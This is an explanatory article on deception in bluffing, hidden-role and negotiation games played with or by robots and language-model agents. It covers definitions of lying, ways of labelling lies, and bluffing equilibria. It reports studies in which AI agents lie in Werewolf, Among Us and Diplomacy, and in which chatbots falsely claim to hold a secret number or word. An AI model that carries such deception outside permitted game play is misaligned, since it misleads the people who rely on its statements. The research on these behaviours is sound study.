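# Deception by robots and AI agents in games played with humans

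## What counts as a lie in a game, and which games are studied

Many card, dice and party games let players make false statements about things their opponents cannot see. In the card game Bluff, a player lays cards face down and names them, truthfully or not, and the opponent may demand to see them. In Werewolf, a few players pretend to be ordinary villagers while the real villagers try to find them. Researchers use such games because people choose to lie in them, under fixed rules, and because the cards or the end of the game often show who told the truth. A machine playing these games can deceive a person or try to catch a person deceiving it.

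These studies use three kinds of machine player. Robots play face to face with a person, usually with a voice, and in some experiments a hidden human operator controls them. Trained game programs learn their strategy from a very large number of games, often against copies of themselves. Language-model agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read the game as text and write their moves and messages. In much recent work these agents play only one another, and they may deceive each other differently from how they would deceive a person.

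### Lies, deception, bluffs and equivocation

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false. A player who lays down a four and a nine and says "two kings" has lied, but one who says "king" after mistaking a jack for a king has made an honest error.

Deception is broader than lying because it covers any act or statement meant to produce a false belief, even if the statement is true. For example, a player who holds two kings can deceive without lying by laying them down, saying "two kings" and hesitating visibly to invite a challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses the term "double bluff" for a truthful statement that the speaker wants the listener to disbelieve.

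A bluff is a move or claim that misrepresents a player's hidden position for gain. The false claim of "two kings" is both a bluff and a lie. A very large bet on a weak poker hand is a bluff but not a lie, because the bettor has made no statement (Fallis 2009, *What is Lying?*). Other writers use the word differently, and Horn, in *Practice to deceive*, finds no agreement about what bluffing is, even among those who think it important.

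Equivocation is a vague or evasive statement that misleads without being plainly false. For example, if an opponent asks about kings, a player holding three of them might answer that she has never had much luck with kings. Claims in Bluff have fixed wording, so players equivocate more easily in table talk and negotiation.

In *Lies and Deception*, a chapter that also tests how a robot might decide when to lie, Wagner represents lies and deceptions as two overlapping sets. Wagner defines deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. A white lie is not deception in this sense, since it need not benefit the liar. Camouflage is deception because it benefits the animal or soldier who hides, but it is not a lie because it is not a statement.

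White lies fall outside the narrower definition of deception only because of its condition about benefit. A husband who praises a dress he finds ugly still wants his wife to believe him, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes white lies as deceptive. Some lies fall outside even the wider definition. Fallis gives the example of a student who denies plagiarism to a dean who knows he is guilty. The student doesn't expect to fool anyone, but he denies it because the dean punishes only those who confess. A card player can be in the same position if the rules require her to say she is playing kings just after her opponent has picked up all four.

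### The families of games

The games differ in what they hide and in how players discover a false claim. In the simplest group, a player makes a claim about something the opponent cannot see, such as face-down cards. The opponent can challenge the claim by declaring it false, which usually reveals the truth.

In Cheat, the many-player relative of Bluff, the rules affect whether players must lie and whether their lies are revealed. Players deal out the whole pack and discard in turn, the first claiming aces, the next twos, and so on. Pagat's *Cheat / Bullshit / I Doubt It*, a page on a website of card-game rules, notes that a player who has no sevens when sevens are due must play something else, and so must lie. In a variant from the Chinese province of Fujian, players choose the rank themselves, so they could play the whole game honestly, though more slowly than a successful liar. Anyone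 counting lies has to separate forced lies from chosen ones, because a forced lie isn't evidence that the player wanted to lie. In a third version, described in Pagat's *I Doubt It*, everyone claims the same rank until somebody challenges. If all the players pass, the stack leaves the game without anyone learning what was in it.

Mia does the same with two dice and a cup. Under the rules on Board Game Arena, an online games platform, a player rolls in secret, announces a value, true or false, and passes the covered cup on. The next player either lifts the cup to challenge the announcement or accepts it. A player who accepts must then roll and announce something higher, so the pressure to lie rises as the round goes on. In the platform's ranking, only a double or the top roll of 2 and 1 beats a 6 and 5. Eight of the 36 possible rolls do so, so a player who accepts an announcement of 6 and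 5 will have to lie more than three times in four.

False statements are harder to classify in liar's dice. Bell of Lost Souls (2025), a news site for tabletop games, recommends it as an easy first bluffing game, in which the loser of each round gives up a die. In common versions, every player has a cup of dice and bids on what all the dice on the table show together, including those under other people's cups. A false bid may therefore be a guess rather than a lie. Whether a bid the player merely doubts counts as a lie depends on the definition. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, allows that a liar may simply not believe the statement to be true, a looser condition than knowing it to be false.

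In poker, players again hide a hand of cards, but they represent it by betting. If everyone else folds, the winner doesn't have to show the hand, so a successful bluff may never be revealed.

In guessing games, the secret is something one player knows. Fallis gives the example of the television show *Liar's Club*, where celebrities gave bizarre explanations of an unusual object and contestants had to guess which celebrity was not lying. Sometimes play can expose a liar. In *Dishonest opponents*, the game designer Koster gives the example of Go Fish, where players ask one another for cards. A player who lies about not having a card is caught when they lay down a pair that contains it.

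In hidden-role games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, a secret minority must pass as ordinary players while the group talks and votes on whom to throw out. The minority players mix lies with true statements, accusations and silence throughout the conversation, and a werewolf may keep this up until the roles are revealed at the end of the game.

In negotiation games, players cannot see each other's intentions. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map by making and breaking alliances. *It Takes Two to Lie*, a study of human players, had senders mark whether they meant each message truthfully and receivers mark whether they believed it. The senders' marks are necessary because the board shows only that a player broke a promise, and a player who meant the promise when he made it but later changed his mind did not lie.

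### Bluff for two players

In *Detecting Deception in Natural Environments Using Incremental Transfer Learning*, Ahmad, Alzahrani and Ahmad (2024) programmed a small version of the game Bluff. People played against a humanoid Nao robot or with the robot as their adviser, while sensors recorded bodily signs of lying. The researchers chose Bluff over Mafia partly because Mafia is mentally demanding, which may affect how naturally players deceive.

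The pack has 52 cards, four of each of 13 ranks. Each player gets 15, which leaves 22 that neither player holds. The players take turns. On each turn a player chooses two, three or four cards, discards them face down and names their rank, as in "two kings". The opponent then accepts the claim or challenges it. Whoever first gets rid of all their cards wins. If *k* is the number of cards in the discard, a turn can end in four ways:

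| Claim | Opponent's reply | What happens to the cards | Claimant's hand | Opponent's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accepts | They leave the game unseen | *k* fewer | No change |
| False | Accepts | They leave the game unseen | *k* fewer | No change |
| True | Challenges | The opponent sees them and picks them up | *k* fewer | *k* more |
| False | Challenges | The opponent sees them and the claimant takes them back | No change | No change |

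An accepted lie has the same effect as an accepted truth, and the opponent never finds out which it was. A mistaken challenge is penalized more heavily than a caught lie. The mistaken challenger takes up to four new cards, while the caught liar ends the turn with the same number of cards as before, but loses a chance to discard and reveals a few cards to the opponent. Ordinary Cheat penalizes both more heavily, because the loser of a challenge picks up the entire pile.

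The two-card minimum can also force a player to lie. Fifteen cards drawn from 13 ranks must include at least one pair, so everybody can open truthfully. Later, a player may hold only single cards of different ranks, and then every permitted discard requires a lie. Lying is also faster, because an honest player can discard only cards of one rank at a time, while a liar can discard any four and, if nobody challenges, finish in four turns. Ahmad and colleagues give no rule for a player left with a single card.

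### Is a falsehood that the rules allow a lie?

Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that a false "two kings" in Bluff is not a lie, because both players know that the rules permit it. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues reduce liar's dice to a coin toss. One player tosses the coin, looks at it, and announces heads or tails. Heads wins for the player who tossed. If that player announces heads, the other gives in or challenges. The researchers conclude that lying is not really lying when one is supposed to lie, because the opponent knows that the announcement may be false and so does not form a false belief.

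Ekman reaches the same conclusion about poker because players know from its rules that deception will occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly agreed to hear untruths. Joining a game of Bluff looks very much like agreeing to hear them.

Carson's reason applies outside games too. On his account, a liar must vouch for the truth of a statement, and two hardened negotiators who expect each other to misstate their limits do not vouch for the limits they state. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (2015) applies this kind of reasoning to a house seller who calls $90,000 the lowest acceptable price but would take $80,000. It argues that such a claim is typically not a lie, even though it would count as one by dictionary definitions.

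The traditional definition of lying supports the other side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it. The false "two kings" fits, since the player would like the opponent to believe it. The opponent's suspicion doesn't change this, because a statement can be a lie without convincing anyone.

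van Ditmarsch and colleagues themselves concede that one might describe their coin game as attempted lying that a clever opponent sees through. They also call their logical analysis too crude, since a rational opponent would form a view of how probable the announcement is. This second concession does real damage to their "no". If a player announces heads whenever the coin shows heads, and only sometimes when it shows tails, then hearing "heads" should make the opponent think heads more likely than before. The false announcement profits from that shift in belief.

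Fallis keeps what is right in both answers. He writes that the contestants on *Liar's Club* have been lied to, but that it would be crazy for them to complain, because the show gave the celebrities permission to lie. This view suits experiments well, because researchers can use the cards to help determine whether a player knowingly said something false, without deciding whether anyone has a grievance. The drawback is that a person's lies at Bluff are poor evidence of how honest they are when others rely on their word.

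Cheating is different from bluffing because it means breaking the rules. The game Cheat is misleadingly named, since its rules allow players to lie about their cards. Claiming three eights while laying down three eights and a jack would be cheating in most groups, but Pagat records that some allow it as a bluff, subject to the usual challenge. A program that read its opponent's hidden cards from the computer's memory would be cheating even if it never made a false claim.

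Philosophers also disagree about whether a robot can take part in a lie. Under the traditional definition, nobody can lie to something they believe is not a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists robots among the things this rules out, though it also reports objections. Ordinary speakers seem to accept that a robot can lie. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 people in the United States a short story, with no game in it, about a hotel receptionist who tells a guest that the manager is out while believing she is in her office. When the statement was false, 92% called it a lie, whether the receptionist was a human or a robot. When the manager had in fact left, 75% still said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance.

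Readers of the story are told what the robot thinks, but in a real game someone has to work it out. This is fairly easy when a robot or a trained program plays Bluff, because the software records the cards it has put down and anyone can compare its claim with the record. A language-model agent may say something false because it is deceiving its opponent or because it has lost track of its own hand, and we can't tell which from the false statement alone.

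## How do researchers record lies and challenges?

To distinguish a lie from a mistake, researchers have to record both what the player could see and what she said. A computer version of a card game makes this easy, because the program deals the cards and can save every hand. At a real table, somebody has to watch the cards and write down which claims were false.

### From a turn to a row of data

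In two-player Bluff, for example, the program records each turn as one row in a table. When the turn starts, it saves the time and the claimant's whole hand. It then saves the cards she selects, the number and rank she announces, and the time of the announcement. Finally, it saves the opponent's reply, the time of the reply, and the cards each player holds afterwards. The selected cards and the announced rank show whether the claim was true, and the saved hand shows whether she could have made a true claim.

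In their experiments with the Nao robot, Ahmad and colleagues coded each decision as 0 for truth or 1 for deception and noted when the decision period began and ended. They needed these times because the wristband and eye-tracking glasses recorded continuously, without marking turns. The researchers filtered out noise, split the readings at the recorded times, and averaged six measures over each decision period: skin conductance, blood volume pulse, heart rate, skin temperature, blink rate and blink duration. They then averaged these results across decisions to get one profile of each participant when lying and another when honest. This reduces the effect of chance variation, but the profiles no longer show whether a lie came early in a game or at the end, when the player may have had few good cards left.

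Bhutta, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial neural network models*, set the length of each stage of a turn in advance. Ten men played Bluff against another person while a probe on the forehead measured blood oxygen with near-infrared light. In each turn, a player had 15 seconds to arrange his cards and 5 seconds to lay some down and name them, and the opponent then had 10 seconds to respond. An administrator noted which claims were false. The researchers analysed only the signal from the 5-second claim window, reasoning that this was when the player tried to deceive. But a player has probably decided to lie while arranging his cards, and blood oxygen takes several seconds to respond to brain activity. The signal therefore mixes brain activity from planning the lie with activity from telling it.

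### Twenty claims worked through

The invented log below covers two games between a robot and a person named Ana, but leaves out the robot's claims. Ana never challenged a true claim, so she picked up no extra cards. A lie is forced if her hand contains no two cards of the same rank.

| Claim | Ana's hand | Cards played | Announced as | Label | Robot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | | | | | |
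| 1 | A 2 3 4 5 5 7 8 9 9 9 J Q K K | K K | Two kings | True | Accepts |
| 2 | A 2 3 4 5 5 7 8 9 9 9 J Q | 9 9 9 | Three nines | True | Accepts |
| 3 | A 2 3 4 5 5 7 8 J Q | A 3 | Two aces | Free lie | Accepts |
| 4 | 2 4 5 5 7 8 J Q | 4 7 8 | Three sixes | Free lie | Challenges |
| 5 | 2 4 5 5 7 8 J Q | 5 5 | Two fives | True | Challenges |
| 6 | 2 4 7 8 J Q | 4 7 | Two sevens | Forced lie | Accepts |
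| 7 | 2 8 J Q | 8 J | Two jacks | Forced lie | Challenges |
| 8 | 2 8 J Q | 2 8 | Two eights | Forced lie | Accepts |
| 9 | J Q | J Q | Two queens | Forced lie | Challenges |
| 10 | J Q | J Q | Two jacks | Forced lie | Accepts |
| **Game 2** | | | | | |
| 11 | A 3 3 4 6 6 8 8 8 10 10 J J Q Q | Q Q | Two queens | True | Accepts |
| 12 | A 3 3 4 6 6 8 8 8 10 10 J J | A 4 | Two aces | Free lie | Challenges |
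| 13 | A 3 3 4 6 6 8 8 8 10 10 J J | 8 8 8 | Three eights | True | Accepts |
| 14 | A 3 3 4 6 6 10 10 J J | 6 6 | Two sixes | True | Challenges |
| 15 | A 3 3 4 10 10 J J | A 4 | Two fours | Free lie | Challenges |
| 16 | A 3 3 4 10 10 J J | 3 3 | Two threes | True | Accepts |
| 17 | A 4 10 10 J J | A J | Two jacks | Free lie | Challenges |
| 18 | A 4 10 10 J J | J J | Two jacks | True | Challenges |
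| 19 | A 4 10 10 | A 4 | Two aces | Free lie | Accepts |
| 20 | 10 10 | 10 10 | Two tens | True | Accepts |

Four rates describe this play:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lie rate | 6 free lies out of 15 claims where Ana could have told the truth | 40% |
| Challenge rate | 9 challenges out of 20 claims | 45% |
| Share of lies caught | 6 challenged lies out of 11 | 55% |
| Share of true claims wrongly challenged | 3 challenged true claims out of 9 | 33% |

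Neither of the last two rates means much without the other. A robot that challenged 45% of claims at random would, on average, catch 45% of the lies and wrongly challenge 45% of the true claims. Ana's opponent did better on both rates, but with only 20 claims the difference could easily be luck.

The forced lies matter most when comparing the two games. When Ana had a choice, she lied in 40% of her claims in both games (two of five in the first and four of ten in the second). Counting the forced lies makes her seem much more honest in the second game, because seven of her ten claims were false in the first and four of ten in the second. Her first hand contained only three sets of matching cards, and once she had played them, every remaining claim had to be false.

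The first claim of a game is always a free choice, since the opening hand always contains a pair. Whether later claims are free depends partly on how the player has used her pairs. In the second game Ana tried to get rid of her unmatched ace and four while she still held pairs, so she never had to lie. Someone who plays all her pairs honestly at the start will have to lie at the end. Counting only free claims corrects for bad luck with the cards, but not for the effect of strategy.

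Bhutta and colleagues designed their game to force players to lie. They dealt each player 20 cards, at least six of which had no match and could only be discarded by lying. They then excluded two of the 12 players because their answers were predictable, as both had told the truth at first and lied only towards the end. Those two may have been the most honest players, lying only when they had run out of pairs.

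The log also contains five lies that the robot accepted and so never discovered. The robot saw the cards only for the nine claims it challenged, and six of those were false. If the robot or a researcher relied on those nine claims alone, they would estimate that two thirds of Ana's claims were false, when the true share was 55%.

### Ways of labelling a lie

Under the rules of the game, the log records a claim as a lie if it doesn't match the cards. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used the same test on language models playing Bluff, with no human players. These labels take little effort to produce and don't depend on anyone's opinion. They also work when the player believes that nobody is keeping a record. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, people threw dice on a computer and wrote down their first throw on paper, with higher numbers earning more money.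 The researchers told them that a programming defect kept the computer from storing that throw. The computer did store it, and the researchers counted any mismatch between the written and stored numbers as a lie.

A mismatch can still be an honest mistake. Rule-based labels also miss double bluffs, which are true statements that the speaker wants the listener to disbelieve. *Who's the deceiver?* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, 2024) studied these in a two-person game. The sender knows which of two options pays the receiver more and tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which one it is. The receiver then picks an option, and the one that pays the receiver more pays the sender less. In an earlier experiment with this game, Sutter found that about 30% of senders tried to mislead the receiver by telling the truth, and a log that compared messages with payments would list all of them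 as honest.

Sutter found them by asking senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. The best-known dataset of lies in a game, from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), also depends on asking the players. It contains 17,289 messages from 84 people in 12 games of Diplomacy, each of which took more than a month. Senders marked their own lies, and receivers marked the messages they suspected, which is the nearest thing Diplomacy has to a challenge. The dataset also records the season, the players' scores and each message's position in the game, so researchers can see what the liar stood to gain. According to *PU-Lie* (2025), which trains a lie detector on this dataset, about 4.5% of the messages are deceptive, or fewer than 800. Some messages are unmarked, and the detector's training treats unlabelled messages as a mixture of lies and truths.

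Players' marks are reliable only if the players are candid, and Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues found that many are not. They had the same senders play a second game, in which the message itself decided which option was paid out, so senders had no reason to guess whether the receiver would believe it. A sender who chose selfishly in this game had probably been selfish in the first one too, whatever she said afterwards. About 70% of the senders who seemed to have lied to help the receiver turned out to have been making an excuse. Conversely, about 40% of those who seemed to be deceiving with the truth were honest people who expected not to be believed. After adding the second game, the researchers classified 62.5% of senders as deceivers, compared with 49.1% when they used the questions alone.

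Researchers can also check players' marks by comparing their promises with their moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games of Diplomacy in which people played against one another and Cicero, Meta's program. The people marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. Cicero did not mark messages, so the researchers built a detector that worked for both people and Cicero. It identified the moves promised in each message and flagged a broken commitment if the sender's final orders did not include them.

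People marked more of their messages to Cicero as lies than of their messages to each other, but the detector found that they broke commitments to Cicero slightly less often, in 1.2% of messages against 1.5%. They marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing each number by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%, a much smaller relative gap.

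The two methods disagree partly because one measures lies and the other measures broken promises. A player can lie about what Russia is planning without breaking a promise, or break a sincere promise after a change of mind. The promise detector also makes many errors. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken promises it flagged were genuine, and it missed 29% of the genuine ones.

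Researchers can use both sets of marks to calculate the same rates for Diplomacy as for the Bluff log. People received 2,276 messages from other people, and the senders had marked 45 of these as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages, including only five of the lies. They caught 11% of the lies and wrongly suspected 7% of the other messages, so their suspicions were little better than guesses.

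In hidden-role games, players make so many statements that researchers often have a judge label them. For *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), researchers recorded by hand the roles, night actions and votes in Werewolf-type games played by people. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then labelled each statement as true, false or neutral, based only on what the speaker knew at the time. This rule prevents the model from labelling an honest wrong guess as a lie. The neutral label covers questions, opinions and guesses, such as "I think Paul is suspicious". The labels therefore miss some attempts to deceive, such as when a werewolf says this while knowing that Paul is a villager.

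Some studies treat everything a werewolf says as deceptive instead of having a judge assess each statement. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses Werewolf games written entirely by language models. It compares speakers by role but warns that a speaker's role does not establish whether an individual statement is true.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, tested how closely a model judge agrees with people. All the players were AI agents in a version of Among Us built in Minecraft. Two of the researchers read 48 game logs and listed 23 kinds of deceptive act, from inventing an alibi to pretending to do a task. They had unusually good evidence of intent because the impostors wrote a private line explaining many of their actions. The two people agreed with each other at 0.792 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. The model judge's agreement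 with the people was 0.709, which the paper reports as kappa in one place and as a rank correlation in another. Good agreement shows that judges apply the definitions in the same way, but they can still share a mistake, such as reading a confused statement as a cunning one.

When there are no cards to check, researchers can use contradictions to label lies. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, copied a game of 20 Questions into several parallel conversations and counted it as deception if the language model denied every object it could have chosen. But a language model can contradict itself without having anything to hide. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, asked ChatGPT's voice mode to think of a five-digit number and score a program's guesses. In all five games it said it had a number, but its answers first became impossible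 to reconcile between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said it had forgotten.

In an ordinary chat, the model carries forward little besides the visible conversation, so it has no secret number unless it wrote one there. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces a game in which GPT-5.1, asked to be completely honest, answered that it had no stored word and had been role-playing when it claimed to be thinking of one. The statement "I'm thinking of a word" was false, but the later contradictions did not conceal a real word. Marioriyad and colleagues reduced this problem by making the model write down its chosen object at every turn.

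Neither consistent nor contradictory answers prove whether a host is lying. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that had no number and made up each answer to fit all the earlier ones. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average to finish, exactly as many as with an honest host. Another host without a number gave whichever consistent answer left the most possibilities open, which lengthened the average game to 8.37 guesses. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose having a server choose the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess, so that the player can check the fingerprint when the number is revealed. Researchers can then label answers by the rules again, counting an answer as false if it doesn't match the number.

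### Free and instructed lies

In many laboratory studies of lying, the experimenter decides when the participant lies. *An EEG Dataset of Neural Signatures in a Competitive Two-Player Game* describes one such experiment, which resembles a bluffing game. A player sees a number on a card and reports it to an observer, who watches the player's face and judges whether the report is true. The player must lie or tell the truth according to the card's colour, so only the observer makes a real decision.

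*Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* notes that cueing participants to lie or tell the truth gives researchers control, letting them collect equal numbers of true and false statements, but that cued lies may involve different mental processes from lies people choose to tell. It cites a brain-imaging study by Sip and colleagues in which people chose whether to make true or false claims about a dice throw. Studies of instructed lies had reported activity in one frontal region of the brain, but the false claims in this study did not produce it.

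People lie less often when they can choose whether to lie than when they are instructed to, which leaves researchers with less data and less control over the experiment, as *Deceptively simple* points out. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* adds that perhaps only skilled liars and people with honest faces will choose to lie. A study might then wrongly conclude that liars are calm, because the nervous people chose to tell the truth. Comparing each player's lies with the same player's true claims helps, but players who never lie can't be compared this way. *Telling Lies* describes an experiment that included both chosen and instructed lies. On some trials the participants were told whether to lie or tell the truth about the colour of a square, and on others they chose, so the researchers could compare how long the answers took.

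Foucher and Huckauf studied freely chosen lies in their study *Liar's Dice*, presented at the experimental psychology conference TeaP 2026. The rules resembled those of Mia. A player could contest the other's bid, which ended the round, or accept it, roll new dice and bid higher. In the first experiment 36 people played against a computer, and in the second 42 people played against one another. In both, people responded more slowly when they lied and made fewer but longer fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot). Against another person, liars also blinked less and looked less often at the opponent's face. Players who contested a bid also responded more slowly, blinked less and made fewer, longer fixations, but they looked more at the bidder's face.

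So slow responses and a steady gaze accompany suspicion as well as lying, and researchers who detect these signs on camera need the game log to identify which player is doing which. The rules also complicate the result for liars, because a player who rolls too low has to lie. She must also invent a believable number, while an honest bidder can read hers off the dice, so some of the extra time may be spent picking a number. Comparing forced lies with voluntary ones when the bids are equally high would help separate these causes.

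### Who the opponent is and what it learns

A challenge recorded as the robot's may have been a human operator's decision. Ahmad and colleagues used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden experimenter controlled the Nao robot from a laptop in another room. This keeps the conversation running smoothly, and because participants believe the robot is autonomous, their lies still show how people behave towards such a robot. But the challenge rate and the share of lies caught reflect the operator's judgement unless the operator follows a fixed rule that a program could also follow. In the second experiment, where the Nao advised the participant, its advice followed a strategy set in advance.

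Other researchers do the opposite and present a computer opponent as a person. In *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex*, participants in a brain scanner played a card game against a computer but believed that their opponent was a person in another room, whom they would meet afterwards. Only the participants could see whether the opponent had drawn a winning card, and they were free to lie about it. Every participant faced the same program, and expecting to meet the opponent gave them a reason to care about their reputation. Because they believed the opponent was human, their lies are evidence of how people treat human opponents.

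Players also need to know what the opponent will find out. Accepted lies in Bluff stay secret, so a player can repeat a successful trick without giving the opponent any proof of it. *Deceptive but Not Honest Manipulative Actions Are Associated with Increased Interaction* describes a game with the opposite rule. Twenty-four people told a computer, truthfully or not, which way an arrow pointed, and the computer accepted or rejected each claim. The researchers told them that the computer would then learn the true direction every time and adapt its tactics. Even a successful lie therefore teaches the opponent something about the liar. Lying 40% of the time is riskier in this game than in Bluff, although the recorded lie rate would be the same.

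## When do theories predict that a player will lie?

Ana lied in 40% of the claims where she had a choice. Whether that was too often depends on how likely the robot was to challenge her and on what she stood to gain or lose each time. In the simplest theories, only these factors matter, and a player lies whenever she expects to do better by lying than by telling the truth.

### Counting cards in Bluff

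Suppose a player in two-player Bluff holds a pair and cares only about her card lead, meaning how many fewer cards she holds than her opponent. If she discards the pair honestly, her lead grows by two when he accepts the claim. It grows by four when he challenges, because he has to pick the two cards up. If *p* is the chance of a challenge, her average gain is

2(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 2 + 2*p*.

She could instead discard four cards and lie about them. That gains her four if he accepts and nothing if he challenges, or 4(1 − *p*) on average. The lie is better only if 4(1 − *p*) > 2 + 2*p*, which means *p* must be below 1/3.

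Smaller lies need a more trusting opponent. A three-card lie is better than an honest pair only if *p*, the probability that the opponent challenges, is below 1/5. A two-card lie is never better than an honest pair, because it gains no more if the opponent accepts it and less if he challenges.

The opponent does better on average by challenging any claim that is more likely to be false than true, whatever its size. If he accepts a claim of *k* cards, he falls *k* further behind, whether or not it was true. If he challenges, he loses nothing when the claim is false and falls 2*k* further behind when it is true. If *q* is the chance that the claim is false, challenging puts him 2*k*(1 − *q*) further behind on average, which is less than *k* when *q* is above 1/2. In the log of Ana's games, 55% of her claims were false, so an opponent who knew only that figure should have challenged all of them.

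But an opponent usually knows more, because he can look at his own hand. If he holds a king, he knows that a claim of "four kings" is false. Suppose the player makes this claim on the first turn while she holds no kings. The four kings are then among his 15 cards and the 22 that neither player holds, and he has at least one 89% of the time. If she holds two kings, he has at least one of the others 65% of the time. Both figures are far above 1/3, so a four-card lie is a bad opening against anyone who checks. Adding one other card to a real pair of kings and claiming three is much safer, because he can be certain that she is lying only if he holds both of the other kings, which happens 16% of the time.

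The count also does not include the effect on later turns. Five of Ana's six free lies discarded only two cards, so by the count alone she should have played a pair instead. She may still have been right to lie, because those lies got rid of unmatched cards and let her keep her pairs for later.

A real pair is especially valuable as the last discard. A player whose last claim is true wins whether or not the opponent challenges it, but if she is lying, she wins only if the opponent doesn't challenge. The opponent therefore loses nothing by challenging, however honest she seems, so she needs a real pair to be sure of winning. In her first game, Ana had to lie on her last claim, and she won because the robot accepted it.

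### How often to bluff in poker

The thresholds show when a single lie benefits the player, but they don't give a stable rate of lying. If the opponent rarely challenges, the player should always lie. But if the player always lies, the opponent should always challenge, and then the player should stop lying. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

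Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a small game whose equilibrium is easy to find. One player draws a card that is certain to win or certain to lose. Only she sees it, though both players know how often winning cards come up. She can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet. If she bets, her opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. She always bets with a winning card, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with a losing one.

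Let *P* be the size of the pot and *B* the size of the bet. If the opponent calls a bluff, he wins *P* + *B*, and if he calls a real winner, he loses *B*. When a share *x* of her bets are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good for him if

*x*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *x*)*B*, which gives *x* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

If she bluffs more than this, he should always call, and if she bluffs less, he should always fold. The same reasoning gives his calling rate. A bluff wins her *P* if he folds and loses her *B* if he calls, whereas checking a losing card wins nothing. When he calls a share *c* of her bets, bluffing and checking are equally good for her if

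(1 − *c*)*P* = *cB*, which gives *c* = *P*/(*P* + *B*).

When a player bets the size of the pot, a third of those bets should be bluffs, and the opponent should call half the time. When the player bets half the pot, a quarter should be bluffs, and the opponent should call two-thirds of the time.

*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* works out the case where the bettor has a winning hand a quarter of the time and bets the size of the pot. She should then bluff with one losing hand in six. Out of 24 hands, she would bet her 6 winners and 3 of her 18 losers, so a third of her bets would be bluffs. Suppose each player has put $1 into the pot and the bet is $2. A player who never bluffs loses an average of 50 cents a hand to an opponent who folds whenever she bets. One who always bluffs loses an average of $1.50 a hand to an opponent who always calls. If she bluffs at the equilibrium rate of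 one losing hand in six, she loses an average of 25 cents a hand, whatever her opponent does.

Bluffing at the right rate is not enough if the opponent can predict which bets are bluffs. If a player bluffed on exactly every third bet, her opponent would call those bets and fold to the others. Ferguson and Ferguson warn that varying bet size with the hand is dangerous for the same reason. They add that a player may give herself away through hesitation or nervousness and cannot allow for this because she doesn't know she is doing it. In Bluff, the size of a discard can give a player away. An opening hand contains four of a kind only about once in 15 deals, so most four-card openings will be lies unless the player lies this way very rarely.

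A player also has to choose which hands to bluff with. In a model by the mathematician John von Neumann, each player receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) says that his solution for a bet the size of the pot is to bet with a number above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with anything between. Again, a third of the bets are bluffs. Ferguson and Ferguson explain in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* why a player bluffs with the worst hands rather than middling ones. Any bluff will probably lose if the opponent calls, but a middling hand has a fair chance of winning if the player checks.

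An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the best possible opponent, but it doesn't take full advantage of a weak one. She should never bluff against somebody who calls every bet, and she should bluff every time against somebody who always folds. Real poker is far too large to solve with two short equations, so programmers use algorithms that approximate its equilibria.

### Talk that costs nothing

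A bluff in poker puts money at risk, and a false claim in Bluff can make the player lose a turn. In Diplomacy or Werewolf, the rules let players say almost anything without penalty, and nobody can make them prove it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number, such as the strength of an army, and a receiver who hears a message about it and then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which range the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in part of the proof, but the theorem stands.

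To see why, suppose a player needs between 0 and 100 units of help to hold a border, with every amount equally likely. His ally wants to send exactly what he needs, but he would like 10 more than that. If she believed whatever figure he gave, he would overstate his need by 10. She would start subtracting 10, he would add more, and soon she would learn nothing from his figures.

He can still have a reason to tell the truth if his message is vaguer. Suppose he says "a little" if he needs less than 30 and "a lot" if he needs more, and she then sends the average for that range, 15 or 65. If he needs exactly 30, he would like to receive 40, which is 25 away from both amounts, so he has no reason to prefer either message. He does better by saying "a little" if he needs less than 30 and "a lot" if he needs more, so he tells the truth. If he wanted 25 extra units instead of 10, no division into ranges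 would give him a reason to be truthful, and she should ignore him.

Messages that do not themselves affect payoffs are informative only to the extent that the players' interests align. In two-player Bluff, one player's win is the other's loss, so a player should learn nothing from what the opponent says about their cards outside the formal claims. In Diplomacy, two neighbours may both want to stop a third from growing, so they can believe each other about that while doubting what the other says about long-term plans.

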